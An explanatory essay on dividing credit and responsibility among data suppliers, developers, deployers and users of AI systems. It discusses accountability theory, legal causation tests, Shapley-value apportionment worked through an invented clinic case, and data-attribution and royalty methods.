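# Credit and Responsibility When Many Parties Produce One Outcome: Dividing Shares and Keeping Accountability in AI

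## Who contributes to an AI outcome, and what credit and responsibility mean

Allocating credit and responsibility means deciding, when several parties together produce one outcome, how much of its value each deserves and who must answer for its harm. Business partners face this problem when they split a profit, and courts face it when two careless drivers injure one pedestrian. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have each worked out rules for it. The problem is awkward in artificial intelligence (AI) because so many separate organisations contribute to what a system does. One company gathers the data, another trains a model on it, a third builds the model into a product, and someone else operates the product. Any of them can claim credit for a success or blame the others for an accident.

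### The supply chain

This chain often includes a supplier who provides training data, a developer who builds the model, a deployer who puts it into service, and a user who operates it.

Data suppliers are the most varied group. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists web-scraped collections such as C4, crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and labelling companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. Many people become suppliers without being asked, because scrapers also collect their photographs and posts. A commercial supplier controls how it collects and labels its data and knows how much effort that took, but it seldom learns which products will depend on the data.

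Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, control the choice of data, the training and the tests before release. They know much about their models' limitations but not how people will use them, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Deployers adapt the model to a particular purpose. They are often smaller than developers and have less technical skill, but they make their changes close to where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about failures that developers or deployers have already found. Reed and colleagues also count the recipient as a party, meaning someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

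Names for these parties vary. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. The roles also overlap. Companies that sell access to AI models often refine those models with data from their customers, so a user can become a supplier of data without noticing. A single cloud company may also appear at several points in one chain.

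### The clinic case

In an invented example, a clinic used an AI dosing assistant, a program that recommends how much of a drug to give. The supplier had sold the developer mislabelled patient records, and the developer had skipped a test before releasing the assistant. The clinic, which is the deployer, had switched off a warning. A clinician followed a wrong recommendation, and the dose injured a patient, causing a $900,000 loss.

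Each party has a defence that sounds reasonable on its own. The supplier can argue that a competent developer tests its model and does not simply trust the data. The developer can reply that it shipped the assistant with a warning turned on. The clinic bought a finished product and could not inspect the records behind it. Cooperative game theory has tools for calculating how much smaller the loss would have been if one or two of them had behaved properly.

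### Many hands and the accountability horizon

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson held officials personally responsible for what they helped to cause, unless ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which hides the differences between what its members did.

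Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) extended the problem to computing. Teams build software, partly from components that other companies wrote. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Investigators found software errors, missing hardware safeguards, and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

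Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the contributors to an AI system are now spread across many organisations, some of which have never heard of each other. A software vendor in the 1990s at least assembled the parts into one product. A company that now builds an application on a cloud AI service never holds the model, because the service provider runs it on its own machines and can alter or withdraw it.

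Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which an actor cannot see its own supply chain the accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with, but anything further away may be invisible to it. The chain can also differ from one run to the next. For example, when a camera system detects a face, it may send the image to a separate recognition service, whose result may set off an alert in a third system, so the participants can be fully listed only afterward. Cobbe and colleagues infer this from how companies build and sell cloud services. They did not measure how far particular firms can see, and a large hospital with good lawyers can presumably see further than a small one.

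The horizon matters because nobody can assess a risk properly without knowing both how the developer made the model and where people will use it, and often no single party knows both. Reed and colleagues give reasons why risks stay hidden from the user. Companies keep what they know to themselves, mostly for commercial confidentiality. The company that created a risk may be unaware of it. Some risks arise only when separate technologies are combined. All of these could happen in the clinic case. The developer may have kept quiet about the test it skipped, the supplier may not have noticed its labelling errors, and a warning that stays silent causes harm only when the assistant recommends a wrong dose. Rules requiring AI companies to ask customers what they will use the AI for would extend the horizon, though Cobbe and colleagues think only by a step or two.

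AI agents are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal set by a user. An agent may recruit other agents and call on outside tools as it works, so part of the chain of contributors forms during the task without any person choosing it. Some philosophers conclude that no person is responsible for certain harms that result, and they call this a responsibility gap.

### Credit, blame, accountability and liability

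"Who is responsible?" can be a question about several different things, and much of the confusion about AI harms comes from running them together.

Credit is a claim to a share of the value of a joint result, or of the recognition for it. Moral blame is a judgement that someone did wrong without a good excuse. Two common excuses are that the person could not have known and that they had no control, so the accountability horizon matters for blame as well as for law. Ignorance is a weak excuse for a party that could easily have found out. The developer in the clinic case may not have known that its assistant gave dangerous doses, but testing is meant to reveal such problems.

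Cobbe and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, define accountability as a relation in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which judges the explanation and may impose consequences. Other writers, especially in the United States, use the word for the virtue of being open and responsive. A developer that publishes long, candid documentation of its model may be accountable in the second sense but not the first, if it never answers to anyone who could penalise it.

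Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without blame. In many legal systems, an employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if the employer was careful. A developer that carelessly skips a test is to blame even if its model happens to hurt nobody, but it owes no damages. A clinic might have to explain every injury to a regulator, including those for which it is neither to blame nor liable.

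Blame and liability concern past events, but responsibility can also mean a duty to act in the future. After the injury, the supplier and the developer ought to warn their other customers, and the clinic ought to switch the warning back on. Such duties make most sense for whoever can prevent the next injury, whether or not they were at fault for the last one.

Problems arise when someone without that power is held responsible. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a human therapist on call for several AI systems that give therapy advice in parallel. The therapist gets an alert to take over whenever a system's output contains a listed danger sign. If a patient is harmed, the therapist is formally responsible, but the arrangement gave them very little control over what happened.

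### The 2026 dispute over authorship in mathematics

Authorship of a scientific paper normally brings both credit and responsibility. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) lists among the values of mathematics that authors take credit for a discovery and assume responsibility for its correctness. In 2026, as AI systems began to find important proofs, mathematicians had to ask how authorship should work when the system that found a proof cannot take responsibility for it.

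In May, OpenAI released a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog *Computational Complexity*, its writers had first named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the achievement belonged to the whole company. The post adds that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work.

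The Leiden Declaration, written by sixteen people and published on 2 June, assigns both credit and responsibility to humans. It places responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors", even when a machine did the work. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the text, and more than 2,600 people had signed it by 19 June. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they would credit an AI system with a valid proof. Michael Harris, one of the drafters, discussed this disagreement in August in *Quick clarification on authorship*, on his blog Silicon Reckoner. The same month, Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about how OpenAI had released ten more AI-generated results.

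The question arises well beyond a few famous problems. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

The publishing committee's argument is sound if a byline must both give credit and assign responsibility, because an author who cannot answer for a paper then fails half the requirement. But the argument doesn't settle who found the proof. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, describes tools that can perform research independently and still denies them authorship, because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Pennock holds that scientists who use these tools must oversee them, disclose what the tools contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the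 public. A paper that followed these rules could list as its author a person who answers for a proof that he or she did not find, and state where the proof came from. This arrangement seems workable, and it clearly separates responsibility for the proof from credit for finding it.

People further up the chain can also deserve credit without being answerable for the outcome. A model that finds a proof has learned from the published work of many mathematicians, and Alper and colleagues ask authors to seek out and credit the sources that made a result possible. Those earlier mathematicians may deserve credit, but nobody would expect them to answer for a mistake in the new proof. Companies separate the two less innocently. Nissenbaum observed in the 1990s that software vendors claimed strong property rights in their programs while disclaiming accountability for what the programs did. Cobbe and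 colleagues find that AI service providers do much the same, using contracts that give the provider control over a service but disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use.

### But-for causation

Blaming a party for a harm, or making it pay, normally requires showing that it contributed to the harm. The usual legal test is but-for causation, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applying the test means comparing what happened with what would have happened if only that act had been different. Even this comparison can be difficult with AI. To find out whether the mislabelled records led to the wrong dose, one would want to examine the model that the developer would have trained on correct records, but that model does not exist.

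The test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, had sold the developer mislabelled records, and either batch alone would have produced the same wrong dose. Without A's records, B's would still have caused the injury, and vice versa. So neither supplier counts as a cause under the test, although the patient would have been unhurt if both had sold correct records.

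The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this problem in 1927, in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway*. A fire started by a locomotive had joined a fire of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's timber, which either fire alone would have destroyed. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, since otherwise each wrongdoer could escape liability by blaming the other. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a more general solution, the NESS test, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the harm. A's records, the skipped test and the silent warning suffice without B's records, but they would not suffice without A's. The same reasoning applies to B, so both suppliers count as causes.

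Wright's test corrects the yes-or-no answer about whether a party caused a loss, but it does not divide the loss among the parties. If the patient in the original clinic case would have escaped injury had any one of the three parties behaved properly, then the supplier, the developer and the clinic are each a but-for cause of the entire $900,000 loss. Holding each liable for the full amount gives a total of $2.7 million, and neither test shows how to reduce that to $900,000 or whether the clinic should bear a larger share than the supplier.

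## Dividing an outcome by average marginal contribution: the Shapley value

Dividing a loss takes more than the single comparison in the but-for test, because the harm one party does can depend on who else was careless. Cooperative game theory, the study of how people can divide what they produce together, represents these comparisons as a coalition game. The game consists of a set of players, such as the parties to an accident, and a table of the value or harm every possible group of them would produce.

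Each figure in the table for the clinic case is the harm, in thousands of dollars, that would have followed if only the named parties had been careless. The figures are invented.

| Careless parties | Harm |
|---|---|
| Supplier | 0 |
| Developer | 90 |
| Clinic | 180 |
| Supplier and developer | 360 |
| Supplier and clinic | 180 |
| Developer and clinic | 450 |
| All three | 900 |

Mislabelled records do no harm here by themselves, because the developer's test would catch them. If the developer skips the test, they raise the harm from 90 to 360.

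A party's marginal contribution to a group is the harm it adds by joining. The developer adds 90 when nobody else is careless and 720 when both of the others are. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule that averages these contributions over every order in which the parties could join, which is six orders for three parties.

| Order of joining | Supplier adds | Developer adds | Clinic adds |
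|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, developer, clinic | 0 | 360 | 540 |
| Supplier, clinic, developer | 0 | 720 | 180 |
| Developer, supplier, clinic | 270 | 90 | 540 |
| Developer, clinic, supplier | 450 | 90 | 360 |
| Clinic, supplier, developer | 0 | 720 | 180 |
| Clinic, developer, supplier | 450 | 270 | 180 |
| Average | 195 | 375 | 330 |

The averages are the parties' Shapley values. The supplier would pay $195,000, the developer $375,000 and the clinic $330,000. The orders do not reflect when the parties acted, so the calculation ignores the fact that the supplier acted first.

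For any number n of players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ ( g! (n − g − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G) )

Here v(G) is the table's figure for group G, g is the number of players in G, and the sum runs over every group without i, including the empty group, whose harm is zero. The fraction is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of G come before i. For the supplier, the sum is 0/3 + 270/6 + 0/6 + 450/3, which again gives 195.

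### The axioms

The usual defence of averaging over orders is a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that many people want from a fair division. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, prove this theorem in its modern form, which differs slightly from Shapley's original. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, explain what the axioms mean in tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

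Efficiency, which economists also call budget balance, means that the shares add up to the total, so the patient receives exactly $900,000. Symmetry means that two parties pay the same if they would add the same harm to every group that contains neither of them.

The null player axiom assigns a share of zero to anyone who adds nothing to any group. Ferey and Dehez imagine three people who negligently push a parked car off a mountain while a man named Smith drives too fast on a distant highway. Smith also broke the law, but he owes nothing for the car because his speeding added nothing to the damage.

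Additivity concerns cases that combine separate losses. If polluters ruin two fish farms, each polluter should owe the same total whether a court hears the two claims together or separately. Ferey and Dehez find this the hardest axiom to interpret, but they think it fits the American practice of dividing a harm into parts where possible.

The clinic case shows why these conditions allow only one rule. Any table of harms is a sum of simple pieces, each of which arises only when all the members of a certain group are careless. (A piece can be negative if the members' mistakes partly cancel out.) The developer alone causes 90 and the clinic alone causes 180. The supplier and developer together cause 360, which is 270 more than they cause separately, so their joint piece is 270. The developer and clinic have a joint piece of 180, and the supplier and clinic have none. These pieces add up to 720,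 so the remaining 180 arises only when all three parties are careless.

Within each piece, the members are symmetric and everyone else is a null player, so the members must split the piece equally. Additivity allows a court to add the results. The supplier owes half of 270 plus a third of 180, which is 195. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces this method to the economist John Harsanyi, who described it in 1959.

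### The core

The core is the set of divisions to which no group of players can object. When the total is a harm, every group must pay at least as much as its members would have caused by themselves. If the developer and clinic paid only 400 between them, the supplier would owe the remaining 500. But the developer and clinic would have caused 450 without the supplier, so its bad records added only 450, and it could reasonably object to paying more.

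In the clinic case, a division of the 900 is in the core if the supplier pays no more than 450, the developer pays between 90 and 720, and the clinic pays between 180 and 540. The Shapley shares fall within these limits, and each pair pays at least what it would have caused on its own: the supplier and developer pay 570 and would have caused 360, the supplier and clinic pay 525 and would have caused 180, and the developer and clinic pay 705 and would have caused 450.

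Dehez explains that the Shapley value always lies in the core when a game is convex, meaning that a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The clinic game is convex because each party's carelessness never makes the others' mistakes less harmful. Its core also contains other divisions, such as three equal payments of 300.

### Several wrongdoers and one loss

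Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied these tools to courts that must divide one loss among several wrongdoers. They separated two reasons one wrongdoer might owe more than another, causing more of the harm and behaving worse. The core accounts for causation. They used the weighted Shapley value to account for conduct, so that wrongdoers with larger weights pay a larger share of each part of the harm they helped cause.

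Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, found the same logic in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement's method, a court first breaks the loss into parts according to who caused them. It then divides each part among the people who caused it, using percentages that reflect their responsibility. These percentages serve as the weights.

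Suppose a court thought the developer in the clinic case was twice as blameworthy as either of the others. The supplier and developer would split their joint 270 one to two, the developer and clinic would split their joint 180 two to one, and all three would split the final 180, with 45 for the supplier, 90 for the developer and 45 for the clinic. In total, the supplier would owe 135, the developer 480 and the clinic 285.

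Ferey and Dehez also illustrate the method with an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. The hospital then negligently advised an unnecessary amputation above the knee. The bank paid her whole loss of £165,953 and then claimed a contribution from the hospital trust.

The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank alone had to pay for the fall, since the hospital trust had no part in it. But Mrs Webb would never have met the doctors without the fall, so the court charged the bank 25% of the amputation sum and the trust 75%. The bank therefore owed £81,947 and the trust £84,006. These shares equal the weighted Shapley value with weights of 25 and 75.

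The judges reached this result without game theory, which supports the claim that the formula describes how courts already reason about injuries that grow in stages. The numbers alone would be weak evidence, because in games of this kind every division in the core corresponds to some set of weights. The judges also divided the harm by cause before they considered fault, which is stronger evidence. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that the shares may not give future wrongdoers the best incentives to take care.

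The core is less helpful when a harm had more causes than it needed. In their article on overdetermined causes, Ferey and Dehez describe three firms that pour chemicals into a pond where the victim raises salmon. The fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each, so the large firm was necessary, but either small firm would have been enough to complete the harm. Under the Shapley value, the large firm bears two thirds of the loss and each small firm bears a sixth.

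The core of that game contains only one division, in which the large firm pays everything. Each small firm pays nothing because the fish would have died even without its chemicals. The but-for test gives the same result, which Ferey and Dehez reject as unfair. When two fires each suffice to destroy a house, the core is empty because each fire's owner would have to pay the whole loss. The Shapley value still divides the loss, half to each owner, because it also counts what each fire would have done alone.

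### Cartel damages

European competition law needs a rule for dividing responsibility. Under a 2014 directive, a customer overcharged by a price-fixing cartel can recover the whole loss from any member. That firm can then reclaim money from the others according to their "relative responsibility for the harm caused". The directive does not specify how to measure this. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2021) proposes the Shapley value.

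For each group of firms, the table gives the overcharge a customer would have paid if only that group had colluded. A firm cannot collude alone, so every single-firm entry is zero. In a cartel of two, each firm owes half of the overcharge, whatever its size, because either could have restored competition by refusing to take part.

In a larger cartel, a firm can owe more than its competitors for harm to its own customers, even when all the firms are alike. Napel and Welter imagine identical cement plants spaced evenly around a lake that ships cannot cross. Without the cartel, a builder on the southern shore would mostly have sought competing offers from the southern plants, so collusion among those plants raised the builder's price more than the participation of a plant in the far north did. With n identical firms and simple linear costs and demand, the firm that made the sale owes between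 1/n and half of the overcharge, and its share rises as the firms' products become more different.

The seller can also owe less than the others. In one of their examples, two of three firms compete closely with each other and only weakly with the third. Those two each owe about 35% of the overcharge on the third firm's product, and the third firm owes about 30%, because it would have raised its price considerably even outside the cartel if the other two were colluding.

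Napel and Welter then ran simulations to test whether market shares could replace the Shapley calculation. They compared the Shapley payments with divisions by sales, revenue, profit and number of firms. Each alternative was close to the Shapley payments under some market conditions and far off under others. The same doubt would apply to dividing AI losses by revenue, since a company may earn most of the money from a product but have had little to do with a particular failure.

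### Who counts as a player

A court must choose the players before it can fill in the table, and the choice changes the shares. Suppose the clinic's supplier was abroad and out of reach, so the court treated the supplier's mislabelled records as part of the background. The developer would then cause 360 alone, the clinic 180 alone, and the two together 900. The developer's share would rise from 375 to 540 and the clinic's from 330 to 360.

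The axioms give only limited help in deciding who counts as a player. A null player's share is zero, so including an irrelevant party doesn't change the other shares, but leaving out a relevant one shifts its share to the others. Napel and Welter do not count firms outside the cartel as players, even if those firms raised their own prices in response to it. Ferey and Dehez allow the victim to be a player, which reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share. For an AI system, the candidates might include the clinician, the workers who labelled the records and the volunteers who maintain free software used in the product. The formula cannot determine which of them to include, because that is a legal and moral judgement.

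### Which counterfactual fills the table

Only the last of the seven figures in the clinic table describes something that happened. The others depend on what one assumes would have happened in place of each party's carelessness. The developer's 90 is based on the assumption that the supplier sold correct records. If the supplier had instead sold none, the developer might have bought worse records elsewhere, or never built the assistant at all. Napel and Welter face the same problem with cartels. If one firm had refused to join, the others might have colluded anyway or given up.

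An error in one entry changes everyone's share. If the true figure for the supplier and developer were 480 instead of 360, those two would each owe 20 more and the clinic 40 less. The clinic would therefore have a reason to argue for the higher figure, and could probably find an expert witness to support it.

Injuries that grow in stages require less information, because a court needs only the harm that each wrongdoer added in turn, which it can often observe. For diseases such as those caused by asbestos, where several exposures add to one risk, Ferey and Dehez suggest estimating each group's expected harm from epidemiological models. Napel and Welter quote a practitioner who considers the market data needed for most real cartels "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain". They reply that rough estimates may be enough. In a companion paper, they found that recording only whether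 each smaller cartel could have sustained a significant overcharge worked surprisingly well.

Two people can accept all four axioms and still disagree about the shares if they turn a yes-or-no outcome into numbers differently. Bienvenu and colleagues study which facts in a database are responsible for the answer to a query. Other researchers had calculated Shapley values by giving a group of facts the value 1 if it produced the answer and 0 if it did not. Bienvenu and colleagues object that additivity makes little sense here, since two yes answers would add up to 2. They propose a different measure and prove that it is also a Shapley value, but of a game that assigns different values to the same groups of facts.

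Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*, avoid hypothetical losses. In their model, a disruption passes along a supply chain as each firm it reaches chooses which of its contracts to cancel. The firms agree beforehand that each will pay a fixed fraction of the total loss, even if the disruption never reaches it. Every firm with a choice then pays least when the total loss is smallest, so the firms choose the path that minimizes it. The fractions can reflect how many of the possible paths run through each firm, in which case they equal the Shapley value of a game that counts paths.

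The rule needs only the actual total loss, and it suits companies that have signed a contract together. It would be a strange rule for a court to impose in the clinic case, because the supplier would owe its fixed fraction even if its records had been perfect.

### Too many groups

A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 groups to evaluate, which is 7 for three players, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. Bienvenu and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values is intractable even for some very simple database queries. The standard response is to draw some orders of the players at random, record what each player adds in each order, and average the results. For a wide class of queries, this gives an estimate of guaranteed accuracy in reasonable time, although making it work well in practice is harder.

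Sampling reduces the number of groups to evaluate, but someone still has to find the harm for each sampled group. There is no realistic way to do this for most accidents. It is easier for software, which an engineer can run again with a component removed. Training data takes much more computation, because removing a source can mean training the model again. The Shapley value has become popular among people who build teams of AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as "the canonical starting point" for allocating contributions. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (2025) uses it to reward each agent for its part in a team's score, with negative values for agents that made the team worse. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the same average to measure degrees of responsibility.

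The leave-one-out method takes less computation. It removes each party once from the full group and measures how much the outcome changes. In the clinic case, it assigns 450 to the supplier, 720 to the developer and 540 to the clinic, for a total of 1,710, nearly twice the loss. In the case of the two fires, it assigns zero to both.

### Splitting and merging

Shares under the Shapley value can also change when a company reorganises itself. Suppose the supplier had sold its records through two subsidiaries, and the records caused harm only if both batches were bad. The accident is the same as before, but the game now has four players. Each subsidiary owes 135, so together they owe 270, compared with the 195 the single company owed. The developer's share falls from 375 to 315 and the clinic's from 330 to 315, although neither has done anything different.

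When its parts are substitutes, a company can owe less by splitting up. The two small firms at the salmon pond together owe a third of the loss. If they merged into one firm that poured 60 units, that firm and the large one would both be necessary, and each would owe half. A single company could therefore have saved a sixth of the loss by operating as two. Ferey and Dehez mention that the legal scholar David Fischer used a splitting argument against the NESS test, so the problem is not limited to game theory.

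Adjusting the weights works only some of the time. If each of the supplier's subsidiaries counts as half a player, their joint share returns to 195. The same adjustment at the pond makes matters worse, cutting the small firms' joint share from a third to a sixth. Grouping the players works better. Guillermo Owen's *Values of Games with a Priori Unions* (1977) set out a rule that treats each group as one player when calculating what the groups owe, then divides each group's share among its members. Splitting a company inside its group then leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Grouping also shortens the table. But someone has to decide who belongs together, which is easy for two subsidiaries of one parent and much harder for two independent data sellers whose records happened to contain the same errors.

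### Equal shares and shares by fault

Given these difficulties, a simpler rule such as equal division, which needs no table, may be preferable. Equal division agrees with the Shapley value whenever every party was necessary for the entire harm. If any one of the three parties in the clinic case could have prevented the whole injury, each would owe $300,000 under either rule. Equal division does worse when the parties caused very different amounts of harm. If one driver does $90,000 of damage to a car and another adds $10,000, an equal split charges the second driver $50,000, five times the damage he or she added.

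Dividing by fault is closer to what courts do. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites American model rules that apportion liability by percentage, such as the Uniform Comparative Fault Act. French law combines several approaches, as Bruno Deffains explains in a preface to a reissue of Ferey and Dehez's article on the Restatement. Parties at fault contribute according to the gravity and causal role of what they did. If nobody was at fault, shares depend on causal role alone, and equal shares are the fallback.

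A fault-based rule is attractive because it responds to how people behaved. Under the unweighted Shapley value, a supplier owes the same amount whether it mislabelled the records by mistake or falsified them to save money. A jury would want to distinguish the two, and can do so without estimating what every pair of parties would have caused.

A court that applies percentages of fault to the whole loss may make a party pay for more harm than it caused. The Restatement warns against this one-step method for that reason. If a jury found the supplier 60% at fault for falsifying records, the supplier would owe $540,000, although its records added at most $450,000 to the harm. Dividing the loss by cause first prevents this, but only if someone can estimate the parts. If nobody can, a court following the Restatement can use only the percentages of fault.

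## Estimating what each data source contributed, and paying for it

A developer can estimate what some training data contributed by retraining the model without it and comparing the results, whereas a court usually cannot replay an accident with one party behaving better. Such comparisons underlie data attribution, which traces a model's output to the training examples that influenced it, and data valuation, which scores how useful each example was. Developers can use the scores to remove bad data, and could also use them to decide how much to pay the people who supplied good data.

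### Retraining the model

For training data, the leave-one-out method means retraining the model without one source. It fails here as it did with the two fires, because two owners who supply nearly identical archives would both score about zero.

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats training as a coalition game whose players are data sources, either single examples or whole collections. The value of a group is the performance of a model trained only on that group's data, usually measured on a validation set of examples the model never trains on. Each source's score is its Shapley value, so two identical archives split their joint value equally.

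Every group requires its own trained model, so Ghorbani and Zou sample the orders and stop each run once further data barely changes performance. This still requires training thousands of models for a large dataset. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict the Shapley values for any new output, so the retraining happens only once. Sun, Xiong and colleagues also group examples, much as Owen's rule groups players, but they tested the method only on image classifiers.

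Retraining assumes little about how a model learns, but the value it assigns to an example depends on the rest of the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) therefore proposes averaging an example's value over many datasets drawn from the same population. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models, and retraining measures what a source contributes to such models on average. In the clinic case, though, one would want to know how the mislabelled records affected the particular model that recommended the wrong dose.

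### Computing values during one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by estimating each example's contribution while a single model trains. Each of the many small training steps adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using a small batch of examples. An example's gradient lists how a slight change in each parameter would change the model's error on that example. If a training example's gradient points the same way as a validation example's, learning from the first also reduces the error on the second.

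For a single step, the example's value is approximately

η × (g_train · g_val)

where η is the size of the step and the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Because the Shapley value is additive, the values from all the steps can simply be summed. This first-order version takes almost no longer than ordinary training. A second-order version adds a term for how the examples in a batch interact, which makes near-copies share their value, and takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

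Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, using the Pile, a public text collection. About 16% of the texts had negative values. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same error in about 25% fewer steps. Some of the removed texts were junk, but others may only have been unlike the validation set, so a negative value doesn't prove that a text is bad.

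They also asked GPT-4 to write new passages on the same topics as particular training texts. On average, the original text still ranked about 142nd out of roughly 320,000 for its influence on the new passage, compared with about 20,900th in a search based on shared words. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners deserve compensation even when an output doesn't resemble their work. That conclusion needs a further premise, since copyright generally protects an author's expression and not the ideas or facts in it.

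The method has two practical limits. The developer must have the validation examples before training starts, although saved copies of the partly trained model allow a rougher calculation later. The fast calculation applies to a simple training procedure, so using it with the procedures developers usually prefer requires a further approximation.

### Influence functions, TRAK and LoGra

Influence functions start from a finished model and estimate how an output would change if one example had been missing. The formula is

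influence = g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

where H describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how the rest of the data would pull the model back after the example was gone. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error and that removing one example moves the model only slightly. These assumptions suit simple statistical models much better than neural networks.

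H has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is too many to store for a model with billions of parameters. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) compresses each gradient into a much shorter list using random projection. It then treats the network as if it were a simple classifier, for which statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of removing an example, and averages the results over a handful of trained models. On two standard benchmarks, this was 100 to 1,000 times faster than a retraining method of similar accuracy.

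*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) further reduced the memory and computation needed for compression. Its method, LoGra, never builds the full gradient. For a model with eight billion parameters, the compression matrix shrinks from about 128 terabytes to 1 gigabyte. On a Llama 3 model of that size and a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than the best earlier method that could run. The developer stores the compressed gradients once and searches them whenever someone asks about a new output. Without stored gradients, each round of valuation would cost about as much as one pass through the training data, which for a large model often exceeds $1 million.

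Park and colleagues also proposed a way to check such methods. They train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples it saw, and measure how well the predictions rank the real outputs. This is a better test than looking at the top-scoring examples, because an example can resemble an output without having caused it. But the test assumes that influences add up, which is false when examples can substitute for each other or only have an effect together. Chaimanowong (2026) notes in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that researchers still dispute whether influence functions measure importance at all in large generative models.

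### Shapley royalties

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) turns these ideas into a payment rule. Suppose painters A and B have let a developer train an image model on their work, and a user pays $1 for a picture.

The developer starts with a base model trained only on public-domain material and trains one version with A's paintings, one with B's and one with both. It calculates how likely each model would have been to generate the picture the user received. Suppose A's paintings make the picture 10 times as likely as under the base model, B's make it 1,000 times as likely, and both together 10,000 times. The value of each group is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, which is 1 for A, 3 for B and 4 for the pair. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 3, and the painters' royalty shares are 25% and 75%. If any value were negative,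 the rule would replace it with zero before calculating the shares.

The developer keeps part of the dollar. If it kept 60 cents, A would receive 10 cents and B 30. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest setting the developer's share by treating it as a player too and assigning zero value to any group without it. The developer would then receive half whenever the owners' contributions add up, and more if the owners were substitutes. A service with millions of users would calculate shares for a random sample of outputs and apply the average shares to its total revenue.

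In tests with four famous painters, the artist whose style the picture resembled received the largest share. A language model gave similar results, with medical abstracts receiving the largest share for a passage written like a medical abstract. When a model whose four paid owners were other brands was asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, the four shares came out nearly equal. Wang, Deng and colleagues count this as a success because no owner was favoured. However, the shares always add up to 100%, so the four brands would split the entire royalty for a logo that didn't draw particularly on any of their data. Avoiding this would require knowing how much money the owners' data had earned, and the logarithm is only a stand-in for that amount.

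### Choosing what to measure

Using the logarithm is a choice that affects the shares. If the developer in the example valued each group by the increase in probability instead, A's share would rise from 25% to 45%, because A's paintings add far more probability when B's are already there. Both calculations use the Shapley value and satisfy its axioms. Other researchers use accuracy on a test set or the model's confidence in one answer, and Chaimanowong finds no consensus on which measure is fair.

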